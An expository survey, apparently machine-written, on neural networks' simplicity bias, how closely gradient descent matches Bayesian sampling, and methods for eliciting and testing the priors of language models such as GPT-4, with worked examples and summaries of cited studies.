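The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The result applies when the rule that turns weights into functions is simple and many settings of the weights give the same function.

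The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so simple functions can still be rare, even though very probable functions must be simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues also point out that the bound does not prove that networks are biased. It describes the form a bias would take, and the evidence for one comes from sampling.

Some architectures have a stronger bias than others. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that adding layers with the ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) to infinitely wide networks strengthens the bias towards functions that give almost every input the same output. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the bias towards simplicity depends especially on the activation function and can sometimes make a network perform worse.

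### From the prior to a posterior

Suppose that a training set S gives the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs. The likelihood is 1 for a function that matches all of them and 0 for any other. For the functions that fit, Bayes' rule therefore becomes

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. We could sample from this posterior without any training, by drawing random weights repeatedly and throwing away every network that gets a training example wrong.

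If two functions fit the data equally well and have priors of 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰, the first is 1,024 times as probable as the second, both before and after seeing the data. But complex functions far outnumber simple ones. If 1,024 functions, each with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, fit the data, together they are as probable as the single function with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰. To generalise well on simple tasks, a learner must prefer simple functions strongly enough to make up for the number of complex ones.

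The quantity P(S) measures how well the bias suits the data, because it is the probability that a random network gets every training example right. Valle Pérez and colleagues used it to bound the error on new inputs. With m training examples, the average error ε of functions drawn from the posterior satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. Take 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If a random network fits them all with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the error is at most about 10%. A learner with no bias would fit them with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which raises the bound to 51% and makes it useless. For a network trained in the usual way, the guarantee holds only if training picks functions roughly as often as the posterior does.

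### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results left open whether the simplicity bias causes good generalisation or merely accompanies it. Testing this requires varying the bias, which is hard to do in ReLU networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used ten-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and varied the bias by changing σ, the standard deviation of the random initial weights. When σ is small, the network is in what physicists call the ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When σ is large, the network enters a chaotic regime, where each layer magnifies small differences until similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs.

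At σ = 1, the prior resembled that of ReLU networks. At σ = 8, the bias was weaker, although the simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Random networks at σ = 8 nevertheless overwhelmingly computed complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel out, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function with any level of complexity. This is close to the measured result at σ = 1. If P(f) instead falls more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), a random network is 1,024 times as likely to compute a function with a given level of complexity as one with a level 100 units lower.

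The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer test errors than those with σ = 8. They tended to learn functions simpler than the target, while the networks with σ = 8 learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions consistent with the training data did no better than chance on any target.

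Mingard, Rees and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be, without using any trained networks:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ

Here P(K) is the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K, and ε is the share of all inputs that a function gets wrong. The term (1 − ε)ᵐ is therefore the chance that the function fits m random training examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 3% chance of fitting 32 examples, but only 0.003% for 100. The researchers averaged this term over the five functions closest to the target at each level of complexity. They made predictions for three targets, using training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples. At both values of σ, the predictions captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned.

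This is stronger evidence than the difference in test errors, because changing σ also changes how gradient descent behaves, whereas the prediction doesn't involve gradient descent. But the calculation requires the complete target function, so it can't predict performance on a task whose answers are unknown. It also predicts only the complexity of the function a network learns, and two equally complex functions could still differ on many inputs.

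The researchers also found that networks generalised worse on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), as σ or the number of layers increased. They could not calculate the likelihoods for these larger problems, so they could not repeat the prediction.

### Comparing random sampling with gradient descent

In an earlier study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities of individual functions. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images, and repeated the training a million times, starting from new random weights each time. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. After each run, they recorded how the network labelled 100 test images and treated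 each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels as a different function.

A network with random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers could not obtain the posterior by sampling random networks and discarding those that failed to fit. They approximated it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly describes randomly weighted networks with infinitely wide layers. They drew a million samples from this approximate posterior too.

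Both methods produced 913 of the same functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and the two probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The probabilities were similarly correlated for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing, an LSTM that classified film reviews, and several variants of SGD.

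Training settings still affected the error. With Adam, one of these variants, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size increased from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate (the size of each step) then reduced it to 2.14%. The prior was the same in all these cases, so it can't explain the changes. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues regard them as second-order effects, and attribute most of the improvement from 50% error (random guessing) to about 2% to the prior. But for an engineer who already has a working network, halving the error is a big improvement.

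The agreement was much weaker when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the Bayesian samples. The researchers attribute the weaker agreement to the noisy labels making the posterior less concentrated on a few functions. Training then follows the posterior less closely, because differences in prior probability no longer outweigh everything else that affects which function training finds.

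Theory does not guarantee that the two methods will agree. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from a Bayesian posterior if its random noise had the right strength and were the same in every direction and at every point in weight space. Real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether the methods agree, and they can do this only on small problems. Doubling the number of test examples roughly squares the number of samples needed, so the study comparing the methods used at most 100 images or reviews at a time, with two possible labels for each.

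### Simplicity as the length of a logical formula

The Lempel–Ziv measure isn't directly related to what happens inside a network. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) designed a network in which complexity has a more concrete meaning. Each weight in its first layer is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks a condition such as "the first input is on and the third is off", and the network combines these conditions with "or" to give a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each setting of the weights corresponds to one formula, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the units, and the formula's length is the number of non-zero weights in the first layer. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest formula that expresses it.

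Mingard (2025) sampled such networks with four inputs in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of this work. A hundred million random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas tended to be far more common. Parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1, were an exception because they came up less often than other functions with equally long formulas. So formula length does not fully determine the prior, even though it matches the architecture.

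Parity also shows that a function's complexity depends on the measure used. A very short program can compute the parity of seven inputs by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd. But the shortest DNF formula for it has a length of 448, the maximum for any function of seven inputs. When Mingard trained networks on this function, more training data lowered their test accuracy, presumably because changing any one input reverses the answer, while the networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs.

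The thesis also shows how training can add a bias that P(f) doesn't contain. Weight decay multiplies the posterior probability of each function by approximately e^(−λK), where K is the length of its shortest formula and λ is the strength of the decay. With weight decay, the network learned the exact shortest formula for the parity of four inputs and generalised much better. Mingard trained these networks mainly with a method designed to sample from a Bayesian posterior, so their agreement with the prior is not evidence about gradient descent. A greedy search resembling SGD gave similar learning curves, but both methods worked only with discrete weights.

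### How much the optimiser adds

The evidence for the prior is strongest when training changes the weights only slightly. Very wide networks trained in the standard way largely keep the hidden-layer features they started with. Many practical networks learn new features, and Mingard acknowledges that P(f) then does not capture the whole bias. To measure the discrepancy, the thesis estimates the implicit prior of networks trained by SGD. At a very low learning rate, the ranking of functions under this prior was much like that from random networks. At higher learning rates, the prior could become more concentrated on the most probable functions than Zipf's law predicts.

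Gradient descent may have its own simplicity bias. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) finds that some networks trained on Boolean functions first learn terms that involve few inputs, then add terms that involve more. If the prior and the optimiser both favour simple functions, good performance on a simple task can't show which is responsible. The earlier finding that widening a network can help when it is trained with gradient descent but not with random search suggests that the optimiser makes a separate contribution.

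*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the related explanation that networks generalise because good solutions take up most of the volume of weight space. It argues that this explanation is either circular or poorly defined, because whether a solution is good depends on the inputs used to test it. The paper instead appeals to simplicity bias, which researchers can define without knowing the test data. This does not explain why simple functions should be the right ones for a particular task.

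Mingard, Rees and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds, and they do not claim that the prior explains everything about modern AI systems.

### Transformers

The direct comparison between SGD and Bayesian sampling did not include transformers, but researchers have studied their simplicity bias in other ways. In Mingard's thesis, the functions that random transformers compute follow Zipf's law, as they do for several other architectures. We can learn little from this about which functions transformers favour, because the most common functions differ between architectures. The thesis also describes a learner that follows Zipf's law but ignores all structure in its inputs.

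Experiments with Boolean functions provide more specific evidence. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than LSTMs. The bias can also be harmful. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a study in which it was so strong that the researchers could construct noisy datasets that transformers failed to learn from.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that when inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights has zero probability of computing a function whose sensitivity is at least 1 on every input. Sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. One such function, called FIRST, copies the first bit. Its shortest DNF formula has a length of 1, so by that measure it is about as simple as a function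 can be. But because its prior probability is zero, a Bayesian learner with this prior could never learn it from any amount of data. Trained transformers do learn FIRST at practical input lengths. The theorem may not apply to inputs that short, or gradient descent may reach, at least approximately, functions that random sampling would never find.

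## Inferring a language model's priors from its answers

Drawing random weights shows what a network favours before training. Researchers studying a trained language model often have only its answers, and sometimes the probabilities it gives to alternative answers. They use these to test whether the model favours probable text, or to try to reconstruct a whole prior distribution.

### Predicting errors from the probability of text

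The letter-counting and cipher results for GPT-4 come from *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023). The researchers based one of their main predictions on Bayes' rule. When a language model chooses an output for a given input,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the probability of the output as a piece of text, whatever the input. It should not affect the decoding of a cipher, because only one message fits the encoded text and the likelihood should rule out the others. But a network's estimate of the likelihood is imperfect, so several messages remain plausible. Suppose the estimated likelihood favors the right message over a rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 1,000 times as probable as text. The rival then ends up 50 times as probable as the right message. McCoy and colleagues are describing the problem the network has to solve, which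 is Marr's computational level. They do not claim that the network calculates a likelihood and a prior.

To vary the probability of the output, they started with 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. They then encoded the sentences in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4's decoding accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

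The researchers also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at rare ones that are no harder. People often use rot-13 to hide spoilers in online forums, so it appears in Internet text about 60 times as often as a shift of two places. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded rot-13 much more accurately than the shift of two. When decoding a shift of 12, GPT-4 turned a sentence about something not being exactly planned into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The output is fluent English, as expected if P(output) dominates when the likelihood is weak. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

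These percentages come from 2023 models that answered without intermediate steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tasks to a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. In the first tests, its accuracy was hardly lower on rare tasks than on common ones, but its scores were so close to 100% that they could have hidden an effect. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at the rarer reverse alphabetical order. It also used more reasoning tokens on some rare tasks that it got right. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and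 from the second letters with 99.9%, but the second letters took far more tokens.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared how well language models decode English words and nonsense words written in a shift cipher. With a shift of three, GPT-4o decoded all 25 English texts but only 7 of the 25 nonsense texts. With a shift of nine, it decoded 17 English texts and 8 nonsense texts. Musawi and Lu think the model may have memorised the encoded forms of common words. A preference for probable output would produce the same gap, and since nonsense words are both unfamiliar and improbable, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It does show that GPT-4o can produce the correct letter substitutions and still fail to decode the text. When told to write out a substitution table first, it wrote correct tables, but with a shift of six it still got only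 10% of the English texts right.

Better instructions can reduce the deficit. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), automatically generated prompts improve accuracy most on the less common shifts. The paper suggests that these prompts help models handle letters that wrap around from z to a. If so, some errors on rare shifts come from carrying out the procedure badly rather than from favouring probable text. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

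### Iterated learning

A gap in accuracy shows that a model favours some answers, but it does not give the probabilities of particular hypotheses. Iterated learning is a way to estimate them. It began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. Psychologists later used it to measure people's priors, with an experimenter generating the data for each round:

1. The learner sees data d and picks a hypothesis h with its posterior probability, p(h | d).
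2. The experimenter draws new data from p(d | h) and shows them to the learner, who picks again.

This is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard method for sampling from a joint distribution by redrawing each variable in turn, given the current values of the others. After enough rounds, the learner's hypotheses come up in proportion to their prior probabilities, even though the experimenter never asks about the prior.

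To prove this, suppose that at some round the hypothesis has the distribution p(h). The new data then have the distribution p(d) = Σ_h p(d | h) p(h), and the probability that the learner next picks h′ is

Σ_d p(d) p(h′ | d) = Σ_d p(d | h′) p(h′) = p(h′)

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h′ sum to one. So once the chain's distribution matches the prior, it no longer changes.

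It remains to show that the chain gets there from any starting point. Take a coin that is either heads-biased, landing heads 70% of the time, or tails-biased, landing heads 30% of the time. The learner's prior is 0.8 for heads-biased and 0.2 for tails-biased, and it sees one toss per round. After a head, its posterior for heads-biased is 0.56/0.62, or 0.903. After a tail, it is 0.24/0.38, or 0.632. The probability that the learner's next pick is heads-biased therefore depends on its current pick:

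- From heads-biased: 0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 = 0.822
- From tails-biased: 0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.713

If s is the long-run share of heads-biased picks, then s = 0.822s + 0.713(1 − s), which gives s = 0.8, the prior.

Whatever the current pick, the next one has at least a 0.713 probability of being heads-biased and at least a 0.178 probability of being tails-biased. These minimums add up to 0.891, so we can treat 89.1% of picks as draws that ignore the current hypothesis. Only the other 10.9% can depend on it, so the influence of the starting point shrinks to 10.9% of its size each round. A chain that starts at heads-biased has an 82.2% chance of being there after one round and 80.2% after two. The same argument works for any set of hypotheses whose minimum probabilities add up to more than zero. Because the starting point's influence fades and each round preserves the prior, every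 such chain converges to the prior.

The proof assumes that the learner samples from its posterior. A learner that always picked the most probable hypothesis would choose heads-biased whether it saw a head or a tail, so that hypothesis's share of the chain would be 100%.

Similar mathematics applies when developers train a model on its own output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Ren and others that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference.

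### What the chains found in GPT-4

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) appears to be the first paper to use iterated learning to recover a large language model's priors, although Griffiths and two other colleagues had run related chains on BERT, an older language model, in 2022. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each on GPT-4. They set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1 so that it sampled from its own output probabilities. The method assumes that these answers are samples from a Bayesian posterior, but some experiments have found that in-context learning departs from Bayesian updating.

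In one task, GPT-4 read how often a gene had switched on in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and 16 that were not. It then estimated how many out of 100 fragments would switch on in each condition. From these estimates, Zhu and Griffiths calculated two causal strengths, w₀ for background causes and w₁ for the protein. When the protein can only switch the gene on (a generative cause), the probability that an exposed fragment switches on is

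1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

With strengths of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the probability that the gene is on is 0.79. The researchers used this formula to generate the next round's data, and a similar one for preventive causes, which can only switch the gene off. By eye, the resulting priors looked much like those psychologists had recovered from people with the same method.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the elicited priors predicted new answers. They collected further judgments from GPT-4 with 8, 16 or 32 fragments per condition and compared them with the predictions of Bayesian models that differed only in their priors. The uniform prior treats all causal strengths as equally likely, and the "sparse and strong" prior favours a few powerful causes. RMSD, the root-mean-square deviation, measures the typical size of the prediction errors.

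| Type of cause | Measure | Elicited prior | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Correlation | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Generative | RMSD | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Preventive | Correlation | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Preventive | RMSD | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior, but the elicited prior has only a small advantage over a uniform prior, and for preventive causes its errors are slightly larger than the uniform prior's. This may be because the test was weak. With up to 32 fragments in each condition, the data largely determine the answer, so models with quite different priors make similar predictions.

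The researchers also studied six everyday quantities, such as lifespans, film takings and the reigns of pharaohs. For lifespans, GPT-4 was given a man's current age and predicted the age he would reach. The next prompt used an age drawn uniformly between 1 and that prediction. The peaks of the recovered distributions matched those from human participants. The largest difference was for pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 predicted more accurately. The chains for film takings needed an estimated 11 of the 12 rounds to settle, so few rounds were left to confirm that they had.

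Finally, Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to future events for which direct questions to GPT-4 mostly produced apologies or ranges as wide as 2040 to 2100. They instead asked when AI might surpass humans in all areas if it reached human level by year T, then repeated the question with a new T drawn uniformly between 2024 and the answer. The median was 2042 for superhuman AI, and similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

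### When a chain settles on the wrong distribution

The proof uses p(d | h) for both the rule by which the experimenter generates data and the likelihood that the learner uses to interpret them, but in practice these may differ. *PriorProbe* (2026) warns that a mismatch can bias the chain's final distribution. Suppose the experimenter tosses the coin with a 70% or 30% chance of heads, as before, but the learner thinks these chances are 90% and 10%. A single tail now persuades the learner that the coin is probably tails-biased, and the chain settles on a 69% share for heads-biased instead of 80%. It still settles quickly from any starting point, so the error can't be detected from the chain's behaviour.

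This problem can affect the everyday quantities because their prompts are ambiguous. In the pharaoh task, GPT-4 was told that a pharaoh had already ruled for X years. The experimenter picks X as a random moment in the reign, so any particular value of X is less likely in a longer reign. But the prompt could also mean only that the reign lasted at least X years. Suppose that half of all reigns last 10 years and half last 30, and that a model knows this but interprets the prompt in the second way. After a 10-year answer, X is at most 10, so the next answer is equally likely to be 10 or 30. After a 30-year answer, X exceeds 10 two times in three, and the model must then answer 30 again. In the long run, 25% of the answers are 10 years and 75% are 30, because this interpretation weights each reign's prior probability by its length.

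A model may also not be sampling from a posterior. When GPT-4 estimated the bias of a coin, the chains settled on a U-shaped distribution, with most estimates close to 0% or 100% heads. Zhu and Griffiths point out that human participants produce the same shape. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a learner with no prior would produce it too. This learner sees the number of heads in ten tosses and reports that proportion, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. If it sees six heads, it answers 60%, and the next ten tosses come from a coin with that bias. The proportion drifts at random until a round contains ten heads or none. The learner then answers 100% or 0%, and every later round repeats that result.

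The expected number of heads in each round of these chains equals the number in the round before, so the average over many chains stays the same. If every chain starts with three heads out of ten, 30% of them must end at all heads and 70% at all tails. A chain that starts with five heads has roughly a 60% chance of getting stuck at one extreme within 12 rounds, so Zhu and Griffiths's chains are long enough to produce a U-shaped distribution. Their starting biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 average 0.5, which would make the distribution symmetrical.

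Varying the starting point can show which kind of chain a model produces, because a chain that samples from a posterior eventually stops depending on its starting point, whereas a maximum-likelihood chain does not. Cui and Yu varied the initial number of heads from zero to ten for six models, all with a temperature of 1. The results for GPT-4o mini depended on the starting point in the way the calculation predicts. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single hump around 0.5 from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on a distribution that leaned towards tails. None of these three produced a U shape. When Cui and Yu repeated the lifespan task, all the models settled on similar distributions whatever the starting age. They did not test the original GPT-4, so its U-shaped result could still reflect a prior.

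Reaching the same answer from every starting point does not prove that a chain reveals the model's prior. GPT-4o's chains all ended at all heads, but Cui and Yu attribute this to the model's tendency to avoid predicting zero heads out of 100. Without that answer, all heads is the only extreme where a chain can get stuck. They doubt that GPT-4o's prior is that all coins land heads.

The forecasts raise a similar doubt. A program that answered every question about superhuman AI by adding ten years to the year in the prompt would have no view about when superhuman AI will arrive. But if we drew each new year uniformly between 2024 and the program's previous answer, its answers would settle into a distribution with a median of about 2043, whatever year we started from. That median depends on the ten-year gap and on our choice of a uniform distribution starting in 2024. GPT-4's median of 2042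 may likewise reflect how long it expects the last step to take more than when it expects superhuman AI.

### Working backwards from answer probabilities

Chains are unnecessary if the researcher can read the probabilities of a model's answers. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, by Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, uses these probabilities to infer a prior that many prompts share. For each prompt i, the researchers compare every possible answer with one reference answer and record the log odds, yᵢ. They model these as a sum:

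yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

Here u is the prior in log-odds form, the same for every prompt, and δᵢ is the evidence in prompt i. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The researchers also need a prior for u itself, and choose a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/τ, which makes equal probabilities for all the answers the default. Their maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable u given the data from m prompts. It minimises

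(1/2σ²) Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − u − δᵢ‖² + (τ/2) ‖u‖²

Cheng and his co-authors find the minimum by gradient descent, but it has a simple formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u_MAP = Σᵢ (yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²)

This estimate is the average log odds after subtracting the evidence, multiplied by m/(m + τσ²), which pulls it towards zero. Suppose three prompts without any evidence give log odds of 1, 2 and 3 for one answer over another, and σ² and τ are both 1. The estimate is then 6/4 = 1.5 instead of the plain average of 2, so the favoured answer gets a probability of 82% instead of 88%. With 200 prompts and the same average, the shrinkage would be very small and the estimate would be 1.99.

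The formula also explains why the credible intervals around the recovered priors are narrow. Each component of u has a posterior standard deviation of 1/√(m/σ² + τ), which is close to σ/√m, the usual standard error of an average. Cheng and his co-authors take the narrow intervals as a sign that the data identify the priors well, but any average over enough prompts has a narrow interval. The width does not show whether the model for the log odds is right or whether the network has a prior.

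To check the method, the researchers made up a prior over 26 answers and generated log odds from it, adding noise and evidence that favoured answers 12 and 18. Their estimate, which subtracted the known evidence, closely matched the true prior, while a plain average of the outputs put too much weight on those two answers. Nobody knows what evidence a real prompt gives a language model, so the researchers chose prompts that they expected to contain none.

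Cheng and his co-authors gave three small models 200 strings of random letters, told them that each was text encrypted with a shift cipher, and asked for the shift, from 0 to 25. Random letters favour no shift, so a model without a prior preference would spread its probability evenly, but none of the three did. The two Gemma 3 models concentrated on a few small shifts, and the larger one had a single dominant peak. Cheng and his co-authors suggest this peak might reflect the traditional shift of three. Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more to large shifts.

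They then turned to BBQ, whose questions describe two people and ask which one did something. They used only the ambiguous questions, for which the right answer is that there is not enough information. They sorted the answers into stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unknown, and estimated a separate prior for each of six social categories, such as age and religion. The standard BBQ score measures how far a model leans towards stereotypes, but models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that gives 50% to the stereotypical answer, 30% to the anti-stereotypical one and 20% to "unknown" leans towards the stereotype by 20 percentage points. A model that gives 30%, 10% and 60% leans by the same amount but abstains three times as often.

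The results contained several such cases. The larger Gemma model had similar positive scores for disability and religion. On disability, it rarely chose "unknown" and often chose both the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers. On religion, it mostly chose "unknown" and favoured the stereotypical answer in the rest. The smaller Gemma model often divided its probability about equally between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers. This keeps the score low even though the model is guessing about people without evidence. These distinctions are useful, but averaging the three answer probabilities directly would reveal much the same patterns, because the evidence term was constant in both experiments and so the estimate was only a slightly shrunken average of the log odds.

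### Beliefs and preferences for answer tokens

The shift-cipher experiment recovers a preference for certain numbers, which need not be a belief about ciphers. People write "3" more often than "17" in all sorts of text, and McCoy and colleagues found that language models favour probable text even when it is the wrong answer. Suppose a model has a preference c for certain answer tokens whatever the question. The log odds are then

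yᵢ = u + c + δᵢ + noise

Averaging over prompts recovers only the sum u + c. Increasing u by 1 and reducing c by 1 leaves every observation unchanged, so more prompts of the same kind cannot separate belief from token preference. Also, if a model's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the probability of "1" as the next token includes answers from 10 to 19, unless the researcher also requires the answer to end after the 1.

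The researcher could separate the model's prior over shifts from its preference for certain tokens by changing which token stands for which shift. For example, she could give each of the 26 shifts an arbitrary code word and reassign the code words for each prompt. If the estimate still favoured a shift of three, a preference for the token "3" could not be the reason. If each shift were paired equally often with each code word, any constant preference for particular code words would cancel out of the average log odds.

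The BBQ experiment comes closer to this, because models answered A, B or C and the letters stood for different kinds of answer in different questions. A preference for the letter A cancels out if each kind of answer appears equally often under each letter. If "unknown" instead appeared under A in half of the questions and the stereotypical answer in a quarter, a 1-nat preference for A would add 0.25 nats on average to the log odds of "unknown" over the stereotypical answer.

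Another problem, which changing the letters cannot solve, is that "unknown" is not a hypothesis about what happened. A model might assign a 70% probability to the stereotypical person having done it and still answer "unknown" because its developers trained it to avoid unsupported claims about people. The share for "unknown" therefore measures how readily the model abstains. Only the ratio between the other two answers could reflect a belief about who did it, and training might have changed that ratio too.

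Some researchers compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead of answer tokens. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out that a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as on whether it is true. A familiar falsehood can be more probable than an awkwardly phrased fact. The paper instead asks models to state how likely a claim is, and cites evidence that chat models' stated probabilities are better calibrated than their token probabilities, meaning that they more closely match how often the claims are true. But even a well-calibrated stated probability could differ from the probability that governs the model's other answers.

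### How much depends on the question

Researchers can get a distribution out of the same model in several ways. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compares three of them on survey questions, such as how much people trust vaccines: asking for the probabilities of all the answers at once, collecting single answers to five paraphrases of the question, and reading the log probabilities. The choice often depends on what is practical. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asks models to state whole distributions because repeated sampling and reading the log probabilities were both impractical at the scale of the study. It acknowledges Hu and Levy's argument that reading the probabilities is more faithful, but considers stated distributions good enough for studying whether a model's answers are consistent.

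*AutoElicit*, a 2024 paper, compared two ways of inferring GPT-3.5 Turbo's priors for the coefficients of a regression, which describe how strongly each feature predicts an outcome such as a urinary tract infection. It asked the model to state its priors directly. It also gave the model examples in its prompt, recorded its predictions for new cases, and fitted regressions to those predictions to estimate the prior behind them. The priors estimated from predictions differed from the stated ones and often centred on zero, as if the features were irrelevant. The paper suggests that the model had relevant knowledge but could not use it when predicting from examples. It also considers that the stated priors may be an unreliable record of what the model knows. A third explanation is that the predictions did not come from anything like a regression with a prior, in which case the fitted coefficients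 have no clear meaning.

Changes in wording can also affect the answers, to a degree that depends on the model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared how much the probabilities stated by four models or model settings varied under a fixed prompt with how much they changed when the prompt mentioned scoring by mean squared error. For Llama, the standard deviation under a fixed prompt averaged 0.10, while the typical difference between the two prompts was 0.22. On one dataset, the figures were 0.04 and 0.25. If the wording had no effect, random variation would produce a typical difference of at most about 1.4 times the standard deviation, so the new wording had changed Llama's answers. For DeepSeek and the two GPT settings, the average differences were no larger than random variation would produce.

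Other changes to the prompt have had smaller effects. In *Had enough of experts?* (2024), telling models to play an expert or a non-expert changed the priors they stated somewhat, but the priors differed more between models.

Averaging over several wordings reduces the error in an elicited prior only if the errors from different wordings are at least partly independent. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found that errors from different paraphrases were as strongly correlated as errors from repeating a single prompt, so averaging over five paraphrases would remove no more error than asking the same question five times. The paper also tested whether elicited priors improve predictions from only 20 examples. A prior from one company's model beat the best conventional prior centred on zero in four out of six problems, which is no better than chance.

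## Testing predictions against Bayesian updating

Iterated learning and similar methods recover a prior only if the model updates on data according to Bayes' rule. Researchers can test this without knowing the prior by checking whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other or by comparing them with those of explicit Bayesian models.

### The martingale property

After one late train, the first commuter put the chance of another at 32%. Her forecast will rise to 44% if the next train is late and fall to 26% if it is on time. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, is again 32%. She learns nothing new about the line by imagining the next train, so doing so can't shift her forecast on average.

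This is the martingale property. For a model that has seen n items, it requires that

P(Xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) for every k ≥ 1

The left-hand side is the average of the predictions the model would make after generating the k − 1 items in between. Exchangeability, the condition in de Finetti's theorem, guarantees that the two sides are equal. For k = 2, we sum over the possible values y of the skipped item:

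P(Xₙ₊₂ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_y P(x₁, …, xₙ, y, x) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

= Σ_y P(x₁, …, xₙ, x, y) / P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ)

The second line swaps the last two items, which exchangeability allows. The same swap works for larger k. A model that fails the test therefore can't be applying Bayes' rule to data it treats as exchangeable.

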